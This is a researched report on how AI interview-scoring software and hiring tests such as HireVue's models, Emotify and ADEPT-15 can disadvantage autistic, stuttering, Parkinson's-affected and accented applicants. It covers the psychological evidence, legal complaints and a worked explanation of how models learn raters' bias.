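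The form of the questions might explain why Whelpley and May found the opposite. Their candidates had five minutes to prepare and knew exactly what to cover. The interviews in the other two studies included vague requests such as "Tell me a little bit about yourself", which many autistic people find hard to interpret. When Maras and colleagues replaced these with specific questions on topics such as qualifications and experience, employers' impressions of both groups improved, although the autistic group still got lower ratings for confidence and communication. Software that scores only text would therefore remove part of the disadvantage, and better questions might remove more of it.

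People can also learn to discount a person's manner. May, Whelpley and colleagues (2025), in *How Long Does it Last?*, gave 301 people about half an hour of video training on autism. Two weeks or two months later, the trainees watched the videos from Whelpley and May's experiment, and the researchers told them which candidates were autistic. The trainees still found those candidates more awkward but were just as willing to hire them as the others. The experiment had no untrained group, and some raters may have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for.

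A shorter intervention may work too. In *Disclosing an autism diagnosis improves ratings of candidate performance in employment interviews*, some employers learned that the candidate was autistic, and others also read a page about autism. May and colleagues report that the diagnosis alone improved ratings and the extra page made no further difference. Automated scoring software usually can't take account of a diagnosis in this way because nobody has told it about the diagnosis.

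Having autistic people do the rating would not be enough either. When DeBrabander and colleagues showed short videos to autistic and non-autistic observers, both groups rated autistic people lower on half of the character traits, according to *The influence of interpersonal synchrony and autism on impressions of dyadic interactions*.

### Parkinson's disease and stuttering

Listeners make similar judgments about people with Parkinson's disease. In Jaywant and Pell's 2010 study, *Listener impressions of speakers with Parkinson's disease*, 30 people heard recordings of 18 speakers with the disease and 17 without it. The listeners did not know that any of the speakers were ill. They thought the speakers with Parkinson's were coherent, well organised and easy to follow, but sounded less interested, involved, happy and friendly than the others. Quieter and less fluent speech tended to make the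 impression worse.

Interest and involvement are close to what vendors call engagement, so this experiment is directly relevant to automated scoring. The listeners may have been right that some speakers were less interested, since apathy and depression are both common in Parkinson's disease. But a quiet voice is poor evidence of low interest in someone whose illness weakens the voice.

In 2017, Amick, Chang, Wade and McAuley reported two experiments on stuttering in *Frontiers in Psychology*. The speakers read aloud, so listeners could not be reacting to the speakers' choice of words. Without knowing who stuttered, listeners rated the people who did as less intelligent, less likeable and more anxious. Stuttering does not affect intelligence, so the intelligence ratings were mistaken. The anxiety ratings could be partly right, since social anxiety is more common among people who stutter.

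### Accent

Three research teams have pooled experiments on accent, probably with a good deal of overlap in what they included. The most recent analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025), covers 41 separate effects and 7,596 participants. Interviewees with a standard accent received evaluations 0.46 standard deviations higher than those with a non-standard accent.

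A gap of this size can make a large difference to pass rates when an employer uses a cut-off. Suppose ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the employer sets the cut-off so that 30% of applicants with a standard accent pass. Only about 16% of applicants with a non-standard accent would then pass, even if the two groups were equally able.

The evidence is mostly against the idea that interviewers mark down candidates with accents because they struggle to understand them. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Spence describes an analysis of 27 studies from six countries with 4,576 participants. Whether raters thought a candidate less competent and intelligent predicted the hiring decision, but how easily they could understand the candidate did not. Maindidze and colleagues also found no significant effect of comprehensibility, and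 the bias was not significantly smaller for jobs that require less speaking.

Schulte and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 3,615 participants. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* (2024) reports that raters judged applicants with a non-standard accent or dialect less competent and less employable, even when their answers had the same content. The team found no evidence that HR professionals were less biased than other people, or that raters who themselves spoke non-standard language were fairer. Replacing a developer's raters with professional recruiters therefore seems unlikely to remove accent bias from the labels.

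Findings differ on who faces the most bias. Spence found a bias against women with non-standard accents but none against men, and the Australian National University reports the same result from an experiment there. Maindidze and colleagues found only that the bias was stronger against women. Spence also found no bias between regional accents such as American and British English, while Schulte's team included regional dialects among the varieties that put applicants at a disadvantage. The choice of accents could explain this difference, since some regional accents carry much more prestige than others.

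### Can anyone read an emotion from a face?

Software that scores facial expressions relies on a theory that psychologists dispute. The theory's best-known defender, Paul Ekman, argued that a few basic emotions, including anger, fear and happiness, each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere make and recognise. Many products still sort faces into roughly these categories.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, examined how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, how often people who make that face feel the emotion, and whether the answers hold across cultures and situations. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but Barrett has said they do so less than 30% of the time. People also scowl when they are concentrating, confused, or have the sun in their eyes.

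An invented example shows why the second question matters in an interview. Suppose applicants are angry during 2% of their answers and scowl in 30% of those. Suppose they also scowl in 5% of their other answers because they are thinking. Out of 1,000 answers, six would contain a scowl from anger and 49 would contain a scowl from thinking. If a system labels every scowl as anger, 49 of its 55 labels, or 89%, will be wrong.

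Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in the same issue of the journal. They agreed that six categories are too few, but argued that experiments with posed photographs of six emotions underestimate how much people express, and that the face, voice and body together convey more than twenty kinds of emotion. In 2021 Cowen, Keltner and several colleagues added evidence from software that analyzed about six million online videos from 144 countries. They found that sixteen types of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world.

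That challenges the idea that expressions are mostly local custom. But the software was trained on people's descriptions of faces, so it detected how expressions look to viewers. The videos came with no record of what the people in them felt.

Both sides are also arguing about emotions, which can pass in seconds, while employers want to know about lasting traits such as confidence. Someone who looks happy for two minutes may still be hard to work with. Even if Cowen and colleagues are right about people in general, a pattern across millions of faces is little help in reading a face that illness or injury has partly immobilised. Lawmakers have taken an interest in this dispute, and the EU now bans most emotion inference at work.

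### HireVue gives up facial analysis

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on November 6, 2019. HireVue was still scoring facial expressions at the time. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company deceived applicants by denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue did not claim to identify people by their faces, but the FTC's definition of facial recognition also covers technology that predicts emotion from a face.

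EPIC also called the scoring unfair, because applicants could not see their scores, find out how the system produced them or effectively challenge them. Disability was a smaller part of the complaint. Workforce Bulletin's *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI-Based Facial Scanning Software* mentions an allegation that tracking eye movements was discriminatory. The FTC confirmed to Bloomberg Law that it had received the complaint but declined to comment further.

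HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020, four months after EPIC's complaint, but didn't announce this until January 2021. EPIC (2021) noted that the move came a year after the complaint, which is true only of the announcement. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports the company's explanation that its language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Kevin Parker, then the chief executive, added that what the visual component still contributed "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people".

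Public pressure therefore probably contributed to HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis, though nobody outside the company can say how much. HireVue did not concede that facial analysis was invalid or unfair to disabled people. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told SHRM that facial movements did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs, but added little because they usually "align closely" with what people say.

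This argument works for the average applicant. An applicant with Parkinson's disease or facial paralysis may use enthusiastic words while their face hardly moves. Removing the face from the score could make a large difference to that applicant, but too few applicants have these conditions for the change to show up in overall accuracy. A company that looks only at overall accuracy would have no reason to remove facial analysis for their sake, and might bring it back if a newer version predicted slightly better.

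HireVue kept some measures of voice. Zuloaga said in early 2021 that pauses and tone were small factors in the model and that the company was reviewing them for bias. Parker said the company did not analyze accent or diction.

### What disabled people say about these tools

For *Screened Out*, a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) asked 17 disabled people to try a set of online hiring tests. One was a recorded interview with nine questions. Software then labelled the person's expression in each answer as happy, neutral, disgusted, angry, sad or surprised.

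Fourteen people completed the interview, giving 126 answers in total. The software labelled two of these as happy, both from the same person, and labelled that person's other seven answers as disgust. Across the whole group, 40% of labels were neutral, 18% angry and 17% surprised.

Anyone is unlikely to have been disgusted by seven out of nine interview questions, so the software was almost certainly inaccurate. But Luria and colleagues could not tell whether it was less accurate for disabled people, because they had no non-disabled group for comparison. The same program might label most job applicants angry or surprised. The researchers also used a website that helps people practise for hiring tests, and could not confirm that employers get the same software.

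The participants' comments are more informative about disability. One participant, whose face surgeons had rebuilt after a shotgun injury, could not really smile or frown and said, "My face in resting position looks different". Another pointed out that blind people "might not know how to continually smile". A deaf participant could express tone more accurately by signing, but had no way to know whether the system could process a signed answer. Another participant normally tries to match an interviewer's level of engagement, but had no interviewer to match.

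For *Surveilling Suitability*, Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) held focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled job seekers in the United States, nine of whom had taken an AI interview. An autistic participant expected to lose points for eye contact and intonation, and said, "My tone doesn't always sound how I'm meaning it to." Another said that eye contact was painful on some days, and that a person could ask why but software could not. Some described hiding their disability by rehearsing answers and monitoring their gestures and tone, which takes effort that other applicants can spend on the question.

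Some people in both studies liked being able to do an interview from home, at a time that suited them. But most of Kameswaran and colleagues' participants thought this did not make up for the drawbacks, such as having no chance to explain themselves or to find out how the employer treats disabled staff.

The researchers' questions may have made the answers more negative. They showed participants a HireVue marketing video and told them that systems like HireVue's analyze facial expressions, although HireVue had stopped doing this years earlier. They also discussed features that supposedly detect disability automatically, but acknowledged that it was unclear how these would work. Some participants were therefore objecting to a product that applicants may never encounter. None of the four blind or partially sighted participants had ever taken an AI interview, and the study included no deaf people.

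Samples this small can't show how often these systems mark disabled people down. Kameswaran and colleagues mention that none of the participants who had taken AI interviews had any success with them, but this could be due to chance. If an employer takes one applicant in 20, there is a 63% chance that nine equally good applicants will all be rejected. The study recruited participants through disability groups, Reddit and personal contacts, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to volunteer. No participant could compare their score with the one they would have got without their disability.

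A small sample can reveal problems that a developer had not thought of. One friendly person who physically cannot smile is enough to prove that smiling does not measure friendliness in everyone. A much larger study is needed to find out how many applicants are in a similar position and how many points they lose.

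## Can a test of personality or emotional skill work as a test for autism?

Some hiring tests set a task that requires a trait, or ask about the trait, instead of inferring it from an applicant's face or voice. The applicant clicks on answers, so a stutter or a still face makes no difference. But the ACLU has challenged two of these products, arguing that they measure much the same things as the instruments psychologists use to identify autism.

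### Matching faces to emotions

Criteria Corporation sells Emotify, a 20-minute test of emotional intelligence. The company's help page for employers, *Emotify*, describes the test's three parts. In Matching Faces, applicants identify the emotion on a person's face in 30 rounds of three seconds each. In Emotional Ties, they read about everyday situations and predict the emotional consequences. In Emotions in Action, they choose the most effective way to manage an emotion. The last two parts allow up to a minute per question. The employer receives a score for each part and an overall percentile.

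On October 6, 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the company. They argue that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic applicants. They also say it is probably a medical inquiry, which employers may not make before a job offer.

The obvious comparison is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, developed by the Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues. The test-taker looks at 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around people's eyes and, for each one, picks the best fit from four words such as "alarmed" or "amused". It is mainly a research tool, though some clinicians use it as part of an autism assessment.

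When Baron-Cohen's team published the current version of the Eyes test in 2001, 15 autistic adults averaged 21.9 out of 36 and 122 people from the general population averaged 26.2. Peñuelas-Calvo, Sareen and colleagues (2019), in *The “Reading the Mind in the Eyes” test in autism-spectrum disorders*, pooled later studies and also found that autistic people scored lower. *Assessing social cognition in patients with schizophrenia and healthy controls*, a meta-analysis, reports an average of 25.5 for 23,675 healthy people and 19.8 for people with schizophrenia. A low score therefore isn't specific to autism, and a hiring test of this type could also put people with schizophrenia at a disadvantage.

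Psychologists disagree about what the Eyes test measures. Peñuelas-Calvo and colleagues found that scores rise with verbal IQ among people without autism, so vocabulary probably plays a part. *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance* (Lim, Brewer and colleagues, 2023) found that autistic and non-autistic adults both did better when they chose from four options than when they had to describe the emotion themselves. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which non-autistic people answered in their own words, and only about 40% of their answers matched the intended answer even in whether the emotion was positive or negative. The test can show an average difference between autistic and non-autistic people without measuring social understanding well in either group.

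### Three seconds per face

Emotify seems to use whole faces, so a different experiment is more relevant. In *Intact but Protracted Facial and Prosodic Emotion Recognition Among Autistic Adults* (Jertberg, Begeer and colleagues, 2025), 399 autistic and 370 non-autistic adults looked at 70 photographs of actors' faces. They had up to 20 seconds to label each face as one of six emotions or "neutral". The two groups were equally accurate, but the autistic group took an average of 3.2 seconds to give a correct answer, compared with 2.5 seconds for the non-autistic group.

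Emotify's three-second limit falls between those averages, so an autistic applicant who would have recognised the emotion with more time might run out of it. The comparison is rough, because participants in the experiment chose from seven options and had a much longer time limit, although the researchers asked them to be quick. The autistic group was also about 12 years older, and older people were slower, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age.

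There is a little direct evidence on time limits. *Emotion recognition deficits in children and adolescents with autism spectrum disorder* (2025), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, includes a comparison of nine autistic and nine non-autistic adolescents who did a facial emotion task with and without a time limit. The gap in accuracy between the groups was about 7 percentage points without a limit and 9 with one. With so few people, this is almost no evidence of how much a limit matters.

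Across all 13 studies, autistic children and adolescents were 1.29 standard deviations less accurate, though the confidence interval is wide (0.39 to 2.20). Most job applicants are older, and Peking University's *PKU Research Reveals Hierarchical Structure of Social Functioning Differences in Autism* (2026) reports that experience and compensatory strategies can help autistic people improve with age. This might be why Jertberg and colleagues found no gap in accuracy among adults.

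The test's use of words may also matter. Leung et al. (2021) pooled studies of emotion recognition and found that autistic people did worse on verbal tasks but not on nonverbal ones. The ACLU describes Emotify as matching faces to *descriptions* of emotions, which sounds like a verbal task. A longer time limit and a format without words might remove much of any disadvantage, but Criteria would need to test this with autistic people.

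### Statements about personality

Aon, a large consulting company, sells a personality test called ADEPT-15. People had taken it more than 8 million times by mid-2024, according to *AI Hiring Tools Under Attack* (2024), a briefing from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers.

The test shows two statements at a time, which Aon has paired so that they sound about equally desirable. The applicant picks the one they agree with more and indicates how strongly. They can't skip a pair or agree with both. An algorithm uses the answers so far to choose the next pair from a pool of more than 1,000 statements. The test scores the applicant on up to 15 traits.

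An autistic man took ADEPT-15 while applying for a job at a mid-sized American company, and the ACLU filed a charge with the EEOC on his behalf in late 2023. In May 2024 the ACLU also complained to the FTC that Aon's marketing was deceptive. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) compares seven of the test's statements with two questionnaires that clinicians use to screen adults for autism. One is the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ). Disagreeing with the first two AQ statements below, or agreeing with the last two, raises the AQ score.

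| AQ | ADEPT-15 | Closest ADEPT-15 trait |
|---|---|---|
| "I find it easy to work out what someone is thinking or feeling" from their face | "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face" | Awareness |
| "I enjoy social occasions" | "I tend to avoid large groups of people" | Liveliness |
| "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again" | "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" | Flexibility |
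| "Other people frequently tell me that what I've said is impolite" | "I have been told on occasion that I offended someone without even realizing it" | Awareness |

The traits in the last column are inferred from Aon's definitions, because the ACLU doesn't say which trait each statement counts towards. Awareness is Aon's version of emotional intelligence, Liveliness covers being outgoing and socially confident, and Flexibility covers being adaptable and open-minded. The statements about faces and large groups come from the applicant's memory, so Aon's wording may differ.

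Aon can also score applicants on the same traits without showing them any of these statements. Its video interview product, vidAssess-AI, transcribes an applicant's answers, and a language model then marks phrases as positive or negative signs of ADEPT-15 traits. The scores are therefore subject to the transcription errors described earlier, as well as any problems with the traits themselves.

### Why shared content differs from a correlation

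A developer could stop using speaking rate, which dysarthria lowers, and still try to measure confidence another way. The statement about reading faces is more closely connected to autism. Clinicians diagnose autism partly from persistent differences in social communication, and they learn about these partly by asking the person. A hiring test that includes the same question a clinician uses will tend to get the same answer, which the employer sees as a low score for Awareness.

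The trait the test measures is part of the disability, so Aon can't fix the problem by collecting more data or correcting for an incidental correlation. If Aon removed every question that autistic people answer differently, the test would no longer measure the same trait.

A low score for Awareness may be accurate, since an applicant who reports difficulty reading faces is probably right. Unlike a low confidence score for slurred speech, it isn't construct-irrelevant variance. Checking convergent validity by comparing the results with other tests of emotional intelligence wouldn't reveal a problem, because autistic people tend to score lower on those too. If there is a specification failure, it is the employer's use of Awareness as a stand-in for doing the job well.

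Emotify's time limit can make a score wrong. If an employer wants to know whether an applicant can recognise emotions, and the applicant can do so in four seconds, the applicant should not score zero for that round. Criteria could reply that speed is part of the skill, since real expressions pass quickly, but it would need evidence that the extra second matters at work.

The ACLU's comparison also has limits. The AQ contains many statements about ordinary habits, so almost any questionnaire about sociability will resemble parts of it. Many people who avoid large groups are shy but not autistic. The ACLU also had access to few of Aon's statements, and seven out of more than 1,000 are too few to show how much of a typical applicant's test overlaps with the AQ.

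### How many autistic applicants would fail?

Overlap in content suggests who will score lower, but not by how much. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* collected effect sizes from published meta-analyses and reports a typical gap of 0.8 standard deviations between autistic and non-autistic people in emotion recognition. Suppose a hiring test has a gap this large, scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the employer sets a passing score that 20% of non-autistic applicants fail to reach. About 48% of autistic applicants would then fail.

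Now suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants are autistic, roughly their share of the population. About five of them would fail, along with 198 of the other 990, so only about one in 40 rejected applicants would be autistic. The test would be useless for diagnosing autism, but it would reject autistic applicants at more than twice the rate of other applicants.

The same assumptions imply that about 21% of autistic applicants would beat the average non-autistic applicant. The philosopher Travis LaCroix argued in 2026 that psychologists should give up the idea that autism involves a disability in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in ‘theory of mind’?*, a reply from the University of Cambridge, cites many meta-analyses to defend the idea. But it claims only that autistic people have the disability on average and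 to varying degrees. On either view, an employer can't infer one applicant's skill from a diagnosis.

The true gap on Emotify could be much smaller than 0.8 standard deviations, because faces are only one of the test's three parts. *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism* (2026) found that autistic and non-autistic adults understood emotion concepts equally well, after adjusting for difficulty identifying one's own feelings. If autistic applicants score 0.8 lower on the faces part only, and Criteria weights the three parts equally, the gap in the overall score would be less than 0.5.

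The best evidence about ADEPT-15 comes from other questionnaires. Aon based ten of its 15 traits on the Big Five, the most widely used model of personality. The ACLU cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Lodi-Smith and colleagues in which autism was associated with higher neuroticism and lower scores on the other four traits (extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness). A gap between autistic and non-autistic people is therefore likely on ADEPT-15, but neither the ACLU nor Aon has published the scores of autistic people who took it.

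The ACLU makes a weaker argument when it suggests that the algorithm pushes autistic people towards extreme scores by showing them more statements aimed at their apparent trait level. Adaptive tests choose statements this way to estimate a person's level more precisely, and there is no obvious reason why this should make the estimate more extreme.

The ACLU also points out that the Awareness score is unreliable. When Aon gave people the test twice, two weeks apart, their two Awareness scores had a correlation of only 0.44. Ten of the 15 traits fell below 0.7, the minimum that Aon tells employers to insist on in a blog post. This is a serious weakness in a hiring test, but it would also make the test worse at separating autistic from non-autistic people. Random error multiplies a standardised gap by the square root of the reliability, here about 0.66, so a true gap of one standard deviation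 would be measured as about two thirds of a standard deviation.

### Jobs that need the skill

Some employers have good reason to care about emotion recognition. A nurse who misses signs of distress, for example, may give worse care. *It Works Without Words*, which introduces a face-matching test for working adults, notes that the skill can matter for job performance, leadership and bargaining. The test avoids language because its developers thought existing tests partly measured how well people knew the language they worked in. Avoiding language would help applicants who work in a second language, and perhaps autistic applicants too.

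But Criteria describes Emotify as "appropriate for any role", and Aon markets ADEPT-15 for all functions and levels, and includes it in a set of tests for drivers and machine operators. Driving a lorry does not seem to require identifying a stranger's emotion within three seconds or enjoying large groups.

Even for a nurse, a test score may not predict job performance well. Jertberg and colleagues cite research linking autistic people's emotion recognition in the laboratory to their everyday social functioning, which supports the vendors' case. The ACLU cites Davis and Crompton, who argue that such tests reflect how non-autistic people interact and are unlikely to predict an autistic person's social skills in real life. An autistic nurse might recognize a patient's distress from what the patient says, or by asking. An employer could find out whether the test works for a particular job by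 comparing scores with performance, provided it had hired enough people with low scores.

### Replies from the vendors and the state of the cases

Neither company appears to have published a detailed answer to the complaints, so the case for their tests has to come mostly from their marketing. Criteria says Emotify lets employers compare results "with no influence from self-report or other potential biases". An objective score removes one source of bias, the opinion of an interviewer who dislikes an applicant's manner, but it doesn't show that the skill is relevant to the job or that three seconds is long enough.

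Aon says it developed ADEPT-15 to have minimal differences by disability status. In 166 pages of technical documentation, the ACLU found only one relevant step, a check of the test's statements by outside lawyers. The examples given were words such as "seeing" and "hearing". The ACLU found no mention of consulting autistic people or experts on autism.

The one piece of evidence in Aon's favor is a case study in which it reported that candidates who disclosed a disability passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. But that group could include people with any disability, and autistic people may be a small part of it. If one in 20 were autistic and all of them failed, while half of the others passed, the group's pass rate would still be 47.5%.

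No agency has publicly ruled on either product. The California complaint was two months old in early December 2026. Fisher Phillips expected the 2023 charge against Aon to lead to a federal lawsuit, and its *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* (2025) still listed the FTC complaint as pending. The EEOC's 2025 instruction to close charges based solely on unintentional discrimination may have ended some or all of the charge against Aon. EEOC proceedings are confidential, and neither side has announced an outcome.

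## How does a scoring model learn to mark down a disability?

A scoring model can give people who stutter lower scores even if no developer wrote a rule against stuttering. The model learns to predict raters' judgments. If those raters mark down disabled speakers, and something in the data reveals who those speakers are, the model will predict the ratings more accurately by marking them down too.

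### How HireVue built its models

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, is HireVue's own account of how it trained its scoring models. Four of the five authors worked for the company. They built 15 models, each of which scores one competency, such as adaptability, composure or communication.

They started with recorded answers from people applying for real jobs in the United States, mostly entry-level ones. They used nearly 30,000 answers for communication and between about 1,400 and 2,800 for each of the other competencies.

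The team then hired 30 people to rate the answers. These raters had little experience of judging interviews, so they took an introductory session on common biases and did practice ratings for each competency. They used a scale from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), with descriptions of typical behaviour. At least two people rated each video separately, and the team averaged their ratings to produce the label.

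Next, software transcribed the answers and turned each transcript into two sets of features. One recorded which of several thousand individual words the applicant had used. The other consisted of 768 numbers from RoBERTa, a language model that represents the meaning of words in context. The final step was ridge regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Training adjusts the weights to bring the scores close to the raters' labels, while keeping the weights small so that the model doesn't rely too much on chance patterns.

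Liff and colleagues left out voice and facial expression because earlier research had found larger differences between groups when models included nonverbal behaviour, because some facial analysis works less well on darker skin, and because applicants may object to software that judges their faces. They did not give disability as a reason.

The raters, however, watched the videos. Their instructions were to judge only the content of the answer, but they could see an applicant's face and hear a stutter. If either affected a rating, the effect became part of the label that the model was trained to predict from the transcript.

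Bias in the communication ratings could also spread to other scores. Liff and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to predict those ratings, then used its output in all 15 models. They also point out that an applicant who communicates poorly gives raters less evidence of other competencies. A rater who struggles to follow a deaf accent might therefore give a low rating for problem solving too.

### Models that predict an impression

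Hickman and colleagues tested how much the choice of training labels matters when they built their research system for assessing personality. They trained one set of models on interviewers' ratings of people in mock interviews and another on the same people's answers to a personality questionnaire.

The first set had an average correlation of 0.41 with the interviewers' ratings, while the second had one of only 0.10 with people's descriptions of themselves. One likely reason is that interviewers judge people from the same visible and audible behaviour that the software measures, while people describing themselves can also draw on thoughts and feelings that a recording doesn't capture.

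This shows that a model can learn to reproduce interviewers' impressions fairly well while learning almost nothing about how people see themselves. The interviewers and the people they rated often disagreed, particularly about conscientiousness, where the correlation between their ratings averaged 0.09. The interviewers may still have been right about people's personalities, because people have reasons to flatter themselves in a questionnaire, as Hickman and colleagues note.

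In all three groups of interviews, people got higher scores for extraversion if they said more words, spoke more loudly, had more peaks of loudness per second (a sign of faster speech) and varied their smile more. Parkinson's disease can reduce all four. An outgoing applicant with the disease could therefore get a low score from the interviewers, and the model's prediction would be accurate if it matched that score.

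### Why detecting disability makes the model more accurate

A simple equation shows how bias in the ratings gets into the model. Suppose that each rating is made up as follows:

$$R = T + bG + e$$

R is the rating and T is the applicant's true level of the trait. G is 1 if the applicant has a particular disability and 0 otherwise, so b is the number of points that raters add or subtract because of the disability. The last term, e, is random error, such as the effect of a rater's mood, and it averages zero among applicants with the same features, x.

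Training usually penalises the square of the difference between the model's prediction and the rating. The best prediction for a group of people with identical features is then their average rating. If three people have ratings of 2, 3 and 4, for example, predicting 3 gives squared errors that add up to 2, while predicting 2 gives a total of 5. With enough data, a flexible model therefore learns the average rating for each set of features:

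$$E[R \mid x] = E[T \mid x] + b \cdot P(G=1 \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the average trait level among people with features x. The second is the raters' bias, b, multiplied by the probability that someone with those features has the disability. If b is negative, the model takes off more points the more an applicant's features resemble those of disabled people.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants stutter, and raters take half a point off for it. Communication skill averages 3.0 among people who stutter and people who don't, and it has no connection with how often an applicant repeats words. The transcripts keep repeated words, which leads to these results:

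| | Many repeated words | Few repeated words |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stutter | 40 | 10 |
| Applicants who don't stutter | 10 | 940 |
| Share who stutter | 80% | 1% |
| Average skill | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average rating | 2.6 | 2.99 |

The model learns to predict a score of 2.6 for everyone whose transcript has many repeated words. Ten of these people don't stutter, but they lose 0.4 points because their transcripts look like those of people who do. The ten people who stutter but have few repeated words lose almost no points.

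Without the information about repeated words, the model's best prediction would be the overall average, 2.975, for everyone. Using that information reduces its average squared error in predicting ratings by 0.0074, but increases its average squared error in predicting skill by exactly the same amount. In this example, the model's entire gain in accuracy in predicting ratings comes from reproducing the raters' bias.

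The gain is tiny because few applicants stutter. In HireVue's data, communication ratings had a standard deviation of 0.73, so a gain of 0.0074 would be only 1.4% of their variance. The harm to an individual is much larger. The model's communication scores had a standard deviation of 0.47, so losing 0.4 points would move an average applicant down to about the 20th percentile.

A real model may learn only part of this penalty, because ridge regression keeps weights small and may give little weight to a word pattern that appears in few transcripts. The penalty is easier to learn if the disability also affects common features, such as the length of an answer. Liff and colleagues compared scores by sex, race and age but not by disability, so their results don't show how large b was or how much of it their models learned.

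The equation also shows when using only text helps. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has facial paralysis that doesn't affect speech, and raters take off half a point when they see it. Nothing in the transcript distinguishes this applicant from anyone else, so the model spreads the penalty over everybody, at 0.0005 points each. HireVue's decision to leave out facial features would protect this applicant almost completely, even if every rater was biased. It would give much less protection to someone whose stutter appears in the transcript.

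### Why deleting disability from the data does not help

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by removing protected characteristics from the data. In the example above, there is nothing to remove, because the model received only the transcripts and the ratings, not G. Even if a developer had a column recording who stutters and deleted it, the average rating of people with many repeated words would still be 2.6, and the model would still learn to predict that rating for them.

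The developer could delete the repeated words as well. But people who stutter might also give shorter answers or avoid words they find hard to say, and the model could use those patterns instead. Each deletion could also remove useful information about the trait, since a short answer sometimes means an applicant has little to say.

During training, keeping the column that records who stutters can make the bias easier to remove. With it, the model can estimate the half-point penalty separately from the effect of repeated words. The developer can then score everyone as if they didn't stutter, which in this example gives all 1,000 applicants the correct average of 3.0. This only works if the penalty explains the whole difference in ratings. If the groups really differ in the trait, the method would remove that difference too, and the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which is the case.

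HireVue used a related method for sex, race and age, adding a penalty during training for differences in average scores between groups. Liff and colleagues report that a stronger penalty makes the scores agree less with the raters. The equation predicts this drop in agreement if some of the difference in ratings between groups is bias, but agreement would also drop if the difference were real.

To apply the penalty, the team needed to know which group each applicant belonged to. The training data didn't include this, so they used software to estimate sex, race and age from a still image of each video. This would not work for disability, because many disabilities are not visible in a photograph. An employer might also object to buying software that guesses which applicants are disabled.

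### The wrong target

Besides learning from biased ratings, a model can predict the wrong thing, receive distorted information about an applicant, or lose accuracy once people learn how to get a high score. These four faults need different remedies.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms attributed to biased algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a developer measures it. Their simplest example is height, which for most purposes can reasonably be measured from a person's feet to the top of their head. Sitting height may matter more for someone who uses a wheelchair, so even an accurate head-to-foot measurement can give the wrong answer.

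An employer usually wants to know how well an applicant will do the job, but the model predicts how enthusiastic or adaptable they seem in the interview. These can differ. HireVue's scale for adaptability describes a novice as someone who reacts negatively to a change and worries about the extra effort, and an expert as someone who sees it as a positive challenge. Another part of the scale covers whether people adjust their behaviour. An autistic applicant might honestly say that a new rota was unpleasant and took a lot of effort to learn, then explain how they mastered it. They could lose points for attitude even if they adapted as well as anyone.

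The best-known example of a wrong target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that chose patients for extra help with complex health problems. It was meant to find the people who needed the most care, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Because access to care was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients, so the software underestimated their needs. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

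Suppose a biased interview-scoring model takes 0.4 points off for a stutter, and two applicants both score 3.5. The one who stutters has an expected skill of 3.9 and the other 3.5, so an employer who treats them as equals underestimates the one who stutters.

The health care case was easier to investigate because medical records contained separate evidence of how ill the patients were. An employer has no comparable record of how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The causes also differ slightly. Spending on a patient depends on access to care as well as need, so it can differ from need even when no doctor misjudges anyone. An interview rating can be wrong because the rater misjudged the applicant, because the trait doesn't matter for the job, or for both reasons.

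Developers decide what a model will predict before they train it, so they can't fix that decision by adjusting the model. *Definition drives design* (Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about health care and disability benefits. It shows that developers with different ideas of what disability is would choose different data and build different systems for the same task. In hiring, a developer who sees a stutter as a communication problem may consider a low communication score correct, while one who thinks the problem lies partly in impatient listeners would want a different measure.

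An employer could train the model on job performance instead of interview ratings. That would bring the target closer to what the employer wants, and Hickman and colleagues suggest it might make the scores harder to fake. But employers often measure performance with supervisors' ratings, which can contain the same bias as interviewers' ratings.

### Biased labels

Raters can introduce bias even when the trait they are scoring is relevant to the job. Communication skill is worth measuring for a job that requires clear explanations, but a rater might still score an applicant's accent instead of the explanation.

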